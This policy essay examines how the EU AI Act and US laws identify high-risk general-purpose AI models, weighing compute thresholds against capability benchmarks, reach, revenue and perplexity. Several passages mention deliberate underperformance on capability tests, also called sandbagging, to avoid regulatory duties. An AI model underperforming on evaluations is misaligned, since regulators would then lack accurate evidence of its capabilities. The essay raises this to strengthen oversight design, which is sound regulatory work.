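Suppose a small model learned from a teacher model, was then trained to reason, and can use tools. Multiplying the gains of 10, 10 and 20 gives 2,000. If the model was trained with 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which the European Commission starts to treat models as general-purpose, its adjusted count would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP, placing it among the most advanced models in Europe. That is hard to believe, because the techniques' benefits partly overlap. A student that has copied a reasoning model's solutions already works step by step, so it gains less from further training in reasoning.

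Davidson and colleagues suspected in 2023 that combined gains would be much lower than the product of the separate gains, but they had too little data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues have since tested it for pre-training by taking a modern transformer and reversing four improvements made since 2017. The product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the measured combined gain was 1.33. When they also included the move from the LSTM to the transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

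They suggest this happens because the parts of a modern design suit one another. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in the original, so swapping only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved. In both tests the product was about 2.7 times too high, but this can't serve as a general correction because the models had at most 29 million parameters and the experiments did not cover reinforcement learning, distillation or tools. Reading the measured figures from individual training runs instead of fitted curves also changes them, from 1.33 to 2.7 and from 7.9 to 5.9.

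The benefit of one technique can also depend on how well the developer carried out another. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers note that the gain from reasoning training may depend on the strength of the base model and the reward model, and that researchers do not understand these interactions well.

### How far recent estimates vary

A complete adjustment would also account for better pre-training methods, but estimates of their effect differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calculates that these methods improved by a factor of 3.5 a year (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 4.8) with one choice of data and assumptions, and by a factor of 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) with another.

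The differences compound, so over three years a rate of 2.7 gives a gain of about 20, while a rate of 3.5 gives about 43. At the ends of the wider interval, the three-year gain is 1.3 or 275. A new model trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore have an adjusted count anywhere from 1.3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP by the standards of three years earlier.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that pre-training efficiency rose 3,360-fold in total between 2012 and 2023, compared with 22,000-fold in an earlier study. When they raised or lowered one of their main inputs by 25%, their estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

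### Model expansion

Model expansion should be easier to convert. A developer trains a small model, uses its parameters as part of a larger one, and then trains the larger model, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. Researchers can measure the saving directly by training the same large model from scratch.

Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at between 20% and 76%, depending on the technique. A saving of *s* corresponds to a gain of

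g = 1 / (1 − s)

so the range is 1.25 to about 4.2. An expanded model with a count of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would have an adjusted count of 5 × 10^24 at the lower end and 1.7 × 10^25 at the upper end, on opposite sides of the EU threshold.

Savings vary widely even within one technique. The method behind the 76% figure achieved that saving on an image model but saved only 39% on the language model BERT. Another method saved 45% on BERT and 23% on a version of GPT-2. These are all small, old models, so the saving for a current one is uncertain.

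Pistillo and Villalobos suggest an EU threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for expanded models, which amounts to assuming that expansion saves half the compute. For a more cautious regulator, they suggest 2 × 10^24. The American figures would be ten times higher. The EU's cumulative count probably already includes the training of both the small model and the large one, so the adjustment only has to cover the saving. If most developers adopted expansion, the regulator could lower the threshold for everyone, as with other gains in efficiency.

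### Thresholds relative to the largest training run

Another way to avoid a fixed number is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. A regulator could, for instance, update the threshold every three months and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing one.

This would keep the number of covered models fairly steady. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast a cumulative total of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. For models within a factor of ten of the largest run, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals running from 6 to 35. The gap is smaller when both counts include only new models. Going by the medians, about 48 new models would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2028, roughly three times the number within a factor of ten of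 the largest run.

Kumar and Manning forecast that 51 to 119 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, with a median of 77, and that 12 to 38 will exceed 10^26, with a median of 24. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, or 10 under more cautious assumptions and 80 under more aggressive ones.

There seems to be no public count for the end of 2026 to compare with these forecasts. A list by Epoch AI that runs to about mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Kumar and Manning's medians were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so 33 by about mid-2025 fits them well. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

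The evidence since the forecast is indirect. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months, which agrees with the forecast. But Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so the number above the American threshold may be near the low end of the forecast.

In its projections, Epoch AI counts R1 and V3 as one model because R1 did not involve a new pre-training run. A regulator that counted every substantially improved version as a separate model would have more models to supervise than Epoch AI projects.

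A moving line does not fix structural misses and may make them worse. In mid-2025 the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a line set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 4.6 × 10^25. R1's training compute is a third of the EU threshold but would have been less than a tenth of the moving one. As the largest runs grow, a small model distilled from a strong one falls further below the line without becoming less capable. One company's enormous run could also raise the line enough to release its competitors from their duties, although their models would be as dangerous as before. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

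If the regulator combined a moving line with adjusted counts, it wouldn't need to know the size of a gain that every model, including the largest, had in equal measure, because that gain would cancel out. The regulator would still have to estimate how much more one model had gained than the others, and these differences cause structural misses.

### Four tests for an adjusted count

A number used as a legal trigger should be available before release. Developers can calculate raw compute before training starts, but they can't measure the gain from an improvement until they have trained and tested the improved model. That may still be before release, but it is too late for duties that apply during training. For the most advanced models, developers would have to extrapolate the gain, because no larger unimproved model exists for comparison. Users may also find new ways to improve a model after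 release.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check the figure. When a developer doesn't disclose its training compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from benchmark scores, which in effect produces an adjusted count. For models whose compute is known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. An outsider with only the scores couldn't tell whether the model had a real gain of nearly a factor of two or the estimate was wrong. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, where an adjustment would matter most.

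Developers could game adjusted counts more easily than raw compute, which they can rarely cut without making the model worse. Davidson and colleagues worry that researchers choose benchmarks that exaggerate their improvements. Under a law based on adjusted counts, developers would instead have an incentive to understate them. Minerva's developer could report the gain of 5 on school word problems and leave out the 1,700 on competition mathematics. A developer could also compare its model with a version that already had some of the improvements, or hold back the model's performance on the tests.

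Adjusted counts would also bring many small developers under the rules. Fine-tuning sometimes takes less than 0.01% of the original training compute. If a small team taught an open model trained with 10^24 FLOP to use tools, and the gain was 20, the model's adjusted count would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The team would face duties that lawmakers designed for companies able to pay for the whole training run.

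A regulator could do better on the first two tests by publishing a fixed, rounded gain for each technique. Developers would know the gain in advance, and an auditor would only have to check the raw compute and whether the developer had used the technique. But using a fixed gain is the same as setting a separate threshold for each class of model, and the gain would be badly wrong for many models. Measuring the gain for each model would be more accurate, but it requires capability tests. Once a regulator has those results, converting them into FLOP only adds error.

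## Criteria other than compute for designating a model

If a regulator has to test a model to work out its adjusted count, it might as well use the test results directly. The EU AI Act already allows this. A general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it, and neither condition requires a particular amount of training compute. The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities.

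### High-impact capabilities without a decision

Article 51(1)(a), as it stood on 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*), covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Benchmarks and other "appropriate technical tools" are supposed to determine whether a model qualifies. No official has to make a decision. According to the Commission's guidelines, a model joins the class, and its provider's duties begin, as soon as it meets the condition.

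A small distilled model that performed as well as the best models would therefore already be in the class, but its provider would probably not have to report it. Read literally, Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission whenever its model meets the capability condition. Under the guidelines' narrower reading, until the Commission adopts a delegated act (a rule that supplements or amends parts of the law), the duty to notify arises only when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or when somebody makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The size of the modification is also measured in compute.

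The provider would also find it hard to know that it had any duties, because the Commission has not specified which tests are appropriate and does not treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level. For now, the capability test mainly helps providers above the threshold, who can use benchmark results to argue that their models don't belong in the class.

### How the Commission designates a model

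Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission designates models one at a time. It can act on its own initiative or in response to a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. Article 90 lets the panel send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and the panel has to give its reasons.

The Commission then uses the criteria in Annex XIII to decide whether the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes this as an overall assessment, so a model doesn't have to meet every criterion. Even after an alert, the Commission "may" designate the model but doesn't have to.

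The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider can request a reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52(1) separately lets the Commission designate models that it discovers without having been notified. In that case, the duties apply from the moment the model met the capability condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify. But the guidelines describe this power as a response to a breach of the duty to notify, so it is of little use against a provider whose model is below the compute threshold and who had nothing to notify.

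The date when the duties start matters most for open models. If a company publishes a model's parameters in January and the Commission designates the model in June, the company has no systemic-risk duties in between unless the model already met the capability condition. By June, people may have made thousands of copies.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of the annex, gives the criteria on parameters, data and compute. The rest are on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The last column of the table contains an assessment of how each criterion could help with a model below the compute threshold.

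| Criterion | What the Commission considers | Use below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | Their number | Makes a small distilled model look unimportant |
| (b) Training data | Quality or size, for example in tokens | Quality could reflect a teacher's well-chosen examples |
| (c) Training compute | FLOP, or estimates of cost, time or energy | Mostly repeats the screen |
| (d) Modalities | Types of input and output, including biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | Could matter for a language model that also works with DNA, but not for a narrow design tool |
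| (e) Capabilities | Benchmarks, number of tasks, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and tools | The most direct evidence about what a model can do |
| (f) Business reach | Impact on the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Could apply to a popular model of any size |
| (g) End-users | Number of registered users | Similar, but with no set number |

Criterion (e) is the most useful for the general models that the screen misses. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. This would help the Commission designate a model that becomes dangerous when it runs as an agent. The annex doesn't list inference compute, so the Commission would have to take it into account when choosing how to run the tests.

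If a model reaches the threshold of 10,000 registered business users established in the EU, the Commission presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the market. The Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model. The annex counts users to whom the model "has been made available", so a model that a cloud company offered to 10,000 business customers might meet the threshold even if few of them had tried it.

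### A standard that moves with the frontier

The Commission might not be able to designate a model that the compute screen missed, even with full information about it. To be designated, the model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which keep improving.

Suppose a frontier model gains the ability to break into well-defended company networks, and two years later a small distilled model can do the same. The small model is as dangerous as the frontier model was, even though it is far less capable than the newest frontier models. A regulator would still want it evaluated, especially if anyone could download it without safeguards.

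The law leaves some room to designate a much weaker model. Under the guidelines, the level of high-impact capabilities is expected to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve", so the Commission could argue that the level depends on a model's danger as well as its rank. Article 51(1)(b) also mentions an equivalent "impact". But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which gives the weaker model's provider a good argument against designation.

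### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of the Commission designating any model below the threshold. The Commission also doesn't appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires, so outsiders can't rule out an unannounced designation.

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amended other parts of the AI Act, including its list of banned practices. The consolidated text of Article 51 from later that month has the original threshold and contains no benchmarks. The Commission does not appear to have since adopted a delegated act to change the threshold or add benchmarks. Under Article 51(3), it must do so when necessary, but it judges when that is.

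In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and the systemic-risk criteria among its "de-prioritised" items. It was unclear whether this ruled out adopting the criteria in 2026. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold.

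Procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models were at the top of the priority list. A regulation now in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets out how enforcement proceedings open and close and how providers can respond to preliminary findings. The Commission therefore has detailed rules for penalising providers, but still relies on the original compute threshold to identify most of the models with the heaviest duties.

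### Benchmarks of general capability

In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published a collection of studies by outside experts that could help fill this gap. Besides the compute study by Erben and colleagues, the collection covers capability, safety tests, reach, generality and modified models. The proposals are the experts' own and do not bind the Commission.

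Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, address the test in Article 51(1)(a). Hobbhahn and colleagues combine results from many existing benchmarks by principal components analysis, a statistical method for summarising scores that tend to rise and fall together. In its simplest form, with one summary score per model, the calculation is

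G_i = Σ_j w_j × (s_ij − m_j) / d_j

Here s_ij is model *i*'s score on benchmark *j*, and m_j and d_j are the mean and standard deviation of all the models' scores on that benchmark. The weights w_j, whose squares add up to one, make G vary as much as possible between models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so G mostly reflects general capability. A regulator could then set a threshold for G.

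Unlike a compute count, this score reflects the capabilities a model gains from distillation or reinforcement learning. But it can hide an unusual strength. For example, if three benchmarks each have a weight of 0.58 and one tests hacking, a model one standard deviation above average on all three has a G of 1.7. A model 2.5 standard deviations above average on hacking, but 0.2 and 0.3 below on the others, has a G of 1.2. A threshold of 1.5 would select the first model and miss the second, which is much better at hacking.

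Hobbhahn and colleagues want a multi-disciplinary expert group to oversee the choice of benchmarks, and they recommend updating the approach every six months. They also discuss how to prevent companies from deliberately underperforming. Deliberate underperformance is a serious problem for any legal test that a company would prefer to fail.

### Safety benchmarks and generality

A model can have modest general abilities and still be dangerous. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a "dual trigger" that combines general capability with tests for particular harms, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. One existing set of tests, AI Luminate, measures how well a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal output across 12 kinds of hazard. Many models fail more than 10% of the time. Unlike a capability score, such tests could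 show that a distilled model had not learned its teacher's refusals.

To limit the cost, Vanschoren would test models in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would get cheap tests of general capability and efficient checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that did well enough on the capability tests, showed warning signs or were meant for high-risk uses would get the expensive tests. The weapons and hacking tests are in the expensive tier, so a generally weak model with one dangerous skill might never be given them. Vanschoren also acknowledges that safety benchmarks are still immature. Cybersecurity benchmarks are fairly well developed, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

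These tests apply only to models that count as general-purpose, which the Commission now judges mainly by compute and type of output. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) address how to make that judgement in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. A conference paper with nearly the same title, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes testing four groups of mental abilities: attention, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. It then combines the results into one measure of generality.

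Designating models by their performance on logic and comprehension questions could cover a very small student model that was broadly capable despite having less than 10^23 FLOP of counted compute. It would do little to flag a protein model, which can't answer such questions however good its designs are.

The collection also includes a study on using changes in behaviour to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A behavioural test would suit low-compute reinforcement learning better than the Commission's one-third rule, because R1-Zero's behaviour changed much more than its training compute did.

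### Counting users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how many people use a model. It defines reach as the number of people who interact with the model directly, excluding people who only read text it generated. Each company that offers a model, including companies that did not develop it, would report monthly how many users had sent more than a set number of requests. The regulator would add up the reports for each model.

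The total has to count users of both developers' services and other companies' products. If a developer sells access to 200 companies, one of which runs an app with three million monthly users, the developer would report only 200 users. Adding the app company's report brings the total to about three million. Röttger and colleagues accept the little double counting this causes. They reject public figures such as downloads and news coverage, because these don't show how many people use a model. They also reject surveys, because people often don't know which model they are using.

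They expect the duty to report to start at thousands of users and cover hundreds of providers. A model's reach would become a relevant factor at a much higher level, perhaps millions of users. That is far above the annex's threshold of 10,000, though the annex counts businesses rather than people.

Counting users could draw attention to a popular distilled model or a cheap reasoning model, but mostly because of dangers other than hacking or weapons. Röttger and colleagues are concerned with political, social and cultural biases, which do little harm in one conversation but may influence a society when millions of people use the same model. They think wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. One skilled user may be enough to cause serious harm through hacking or weapons, and the proposal doesn't count people who run a downloaded model only for themselves. Biological design tools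 would usually have too few users to qualify.

Using reach as a criterion could also bring in many weaker models, and the regulator would need experts on bias as well as on weapons and cyberattacks. Röttger and colleagues leave policymakers to decide whether this is worthwhile despite the practical difficulties.

### Revenue and the size of the firm

The $500 million revenue tests in California and New York apply only to developers already above the compute threshold, so they can't bring in a model that the compute screen missed.

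A law could instead use revenue alone and cover every model from a company above a set threshold, including distilled models and models whose reinforcement learning took little compute. This would have made a large difference in 2026, when most of Anthropic's new models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Accountants can check revenue easily, and the regulator knows the figure before training starts.

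A developer's revenue is a poor indicator of what its models can do. A well-funded start-up may train an excellent model before it has many customers, and a company may give its best model away. A revenue threshold would also exempt universities, which develop most biological models. A company with high revenue may make hundreds of harmless models, and its revenue doesn't help the regulator choose which of its models to test.

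Another approach is to regulate the firm instead of the model. The law could apply to companies whose spending on AI research, or total compute across all their models, exceeds a certain level. These companies would have to manage the risks of everything they develop, including models they use only internally.

Counting compute for a whole firm avoids some of the problems with distillation. If a firm trains a teacher with 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP and fifty students with 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP each, its training total is 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has to divide the teacher's compute among the students or decide whether they are legally the same model. The firm's total could also include failed experiments, which add to its knowledge even when they don't contribute to a particular model.

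A firm-level rule works much less well for developers that regulators don't already watch. The team that made DeepScaleR spent about $4,500, so no reasonable spending threshold would include it. DeepSeek is a harder case. At $2 per chip-hour, pre-training V3 cost about $5.3 million, far below the $100 million that New York's 2025 law used to define a large developer. Counting all of DeepSeek's research spending would give a higher figure, but regulators would need the company to disclose it. Firm-level rules would be most useful for student models and other low-compute models from companies that regulators already watch.

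### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens and the model gives the correct token at position *i* a probability of p_i, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ_i log p_i)

The expression inside the outer brackets is the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If the average loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7. Comparisons between models are fair only if they use the same text and allow for differences in how the models divide it into tokens.

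On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested perplexity as the measure, which was Pachocki's idea, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They intended the proposal to pace development, not to serve as a legal test for designating models, but a regulator could use the same measure for both.

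Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects improvements in pre-training efficiency. If a developer reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model's compute count falls but its perplexity stays the same, so a threshold based on perplexity would go out of date more slowly. Developers can also use small training runs to predict the loss of a large one, so they would often know in advance roughly where a model would fall relative to the threshold.

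Most structural misses would remain under a perplexity criterion. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that regulating by it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The nearly equal losses of GPT-4o and o1 support the first point. The last point is also plausible, because a law that limited only the results of pre-training would give companies a reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

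Inference compute doesn't affect perplexity, because the model's parameters stay the same. A distilled model that learns from its teacher's probabilities during pre-training may predict text better, which would lower its perplexity. But the distilled R1 models learned to reason later, from a small set of examples, so their perplexity at the end of pre-training would be the same as that of the Qwen and Llama models they came from.

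A regulator could test a model's perplexity on protein or DNA sequences, a measure of how well it predicts them. This would reveal some effects of the training data that a compute count does not show, such as Evo 2's weakness on viruses. But a low perplexity would show only that the model had learned the sequences' patterns, and evaluators would still have to find out whether anyone could use the model to cause harm.

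### The criteria compared

The table shows what would happen under each criterion to a dangerous model whose training compute was below the threshold. "Selected" means the regulator would look at the model more closely.

| Criterion | Distilled student | Reliant on inference compute | Improved by cheap reinforcement learning | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability tests | Selected if close to the frontier | Selected if testers allow enough inference | Selected if tests cover the improved skills | Missed |
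| Tests for particular dangers | Selected if testers look for the right danger | Selected if testers allow enough inference | Selected if repeated after training | Selected only with specialised tests and a wider law |
| Designation under Annex XIII | Possible if equivalent to the frontier | Possible, with autonomy and tools as evidence | Possible if equivalent to the frontier | Not possible for a narrow tool |
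| Reach | Selected if popular | Selected if popular | Selected if popular | Usually missed |
| Developer's revenue alone | Selected if from a large company | Selected if from a large company | Selected if from a large company | Missed if from a university |
| Firm's research spending or total compute | Selected if from a large developer | Selected if from a large developer | Selected if from a large developer | Usually missed |
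| Perplexity on ordinary text | Mostly missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Direct tests work best for general models, but they are the slowest and most expensive criterion to apply. A rule based on a firm's revenue or size can be applied earlier and covers several kinds of model, although it depends on who made them. To combine the two, the law could require large developers to test all their new models, and regulators could concentrate their own tests on models from everyone else. Neither criterion would help much with biological tools without a law that covers specialised models, perhaps one based on their training data.

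### Who examines the unflagged models

The main objection to designation is that it works only if somebody has already examined the model, and the Commission has the least information about models below the compute threshold. Compute screens don't have this problem, since a developer can report how much compute it used for training without testing the model.

One reply is that capable models rarely stay secret. DeepSeek published R1's scores when it released the model, and users soon ranked it among the best. The Commission could have started designating it on that public evidence. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU AI Office has also launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models. These are likely to work well for popular models and visible failures,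 but are less likely to reveal a dangerous skill that no customer has reason to try, or a model that its developer uses only internally.

Since August, the Commission has also been able to request information and documents directly from providers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, which suggests that the Office also wrote to providers without such models. It could ask them whether they used a teacher model, how much reinforcement learning they did, and how their models' scores change with more inference compute.

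The Commission could learn only a limited amount this way. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance when documents aren't enough, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model already in the systemic-risk class. For an unflagged model, the Commission would have to rely on the first ground. It could argue that it needs to know whether the model has high-impact capabilities, because if it does, the provider has duties it isn't meeting. But a provider might well contest an evaluation whose real purpose was to find models to designate.

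The answers would also depend on the provider's choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing requires them to disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. A provider that reports a low hacking score should at least have to say how many tokens and attempts it allowed the model.

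A third reply is to run cheap tests on every general-purpose model, as in Vanschoren's first tier. The cost looks manageable. At the average price of AISI's hacking tests, about $10 per run, 100 runs on each of 500 models would cost $500,000, not including staff or test setup. The Commission could test open models without anyone's permission. It could then evaluate a random sample of the passing models more fully to find out what the cheap tests miss.

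The most effective approach may be to make providers do the first round of testing. The Commission would not need a new law, since Article 51(3) already allows it to add benchmarks by delegated act. If it did, reaching a certain score could trigger the duty to notify, as reaching 10^25 FLOP does now. A provider whose distilled model reached that score would have to report it within two weeks, so the Commission would not have to find the model itself. The act would have to set the amount of inference compute used in the tests and require new tests after substantial post-training. Providers would have a reason to score badly, so the Commission would need to repeat some of the tests itself.
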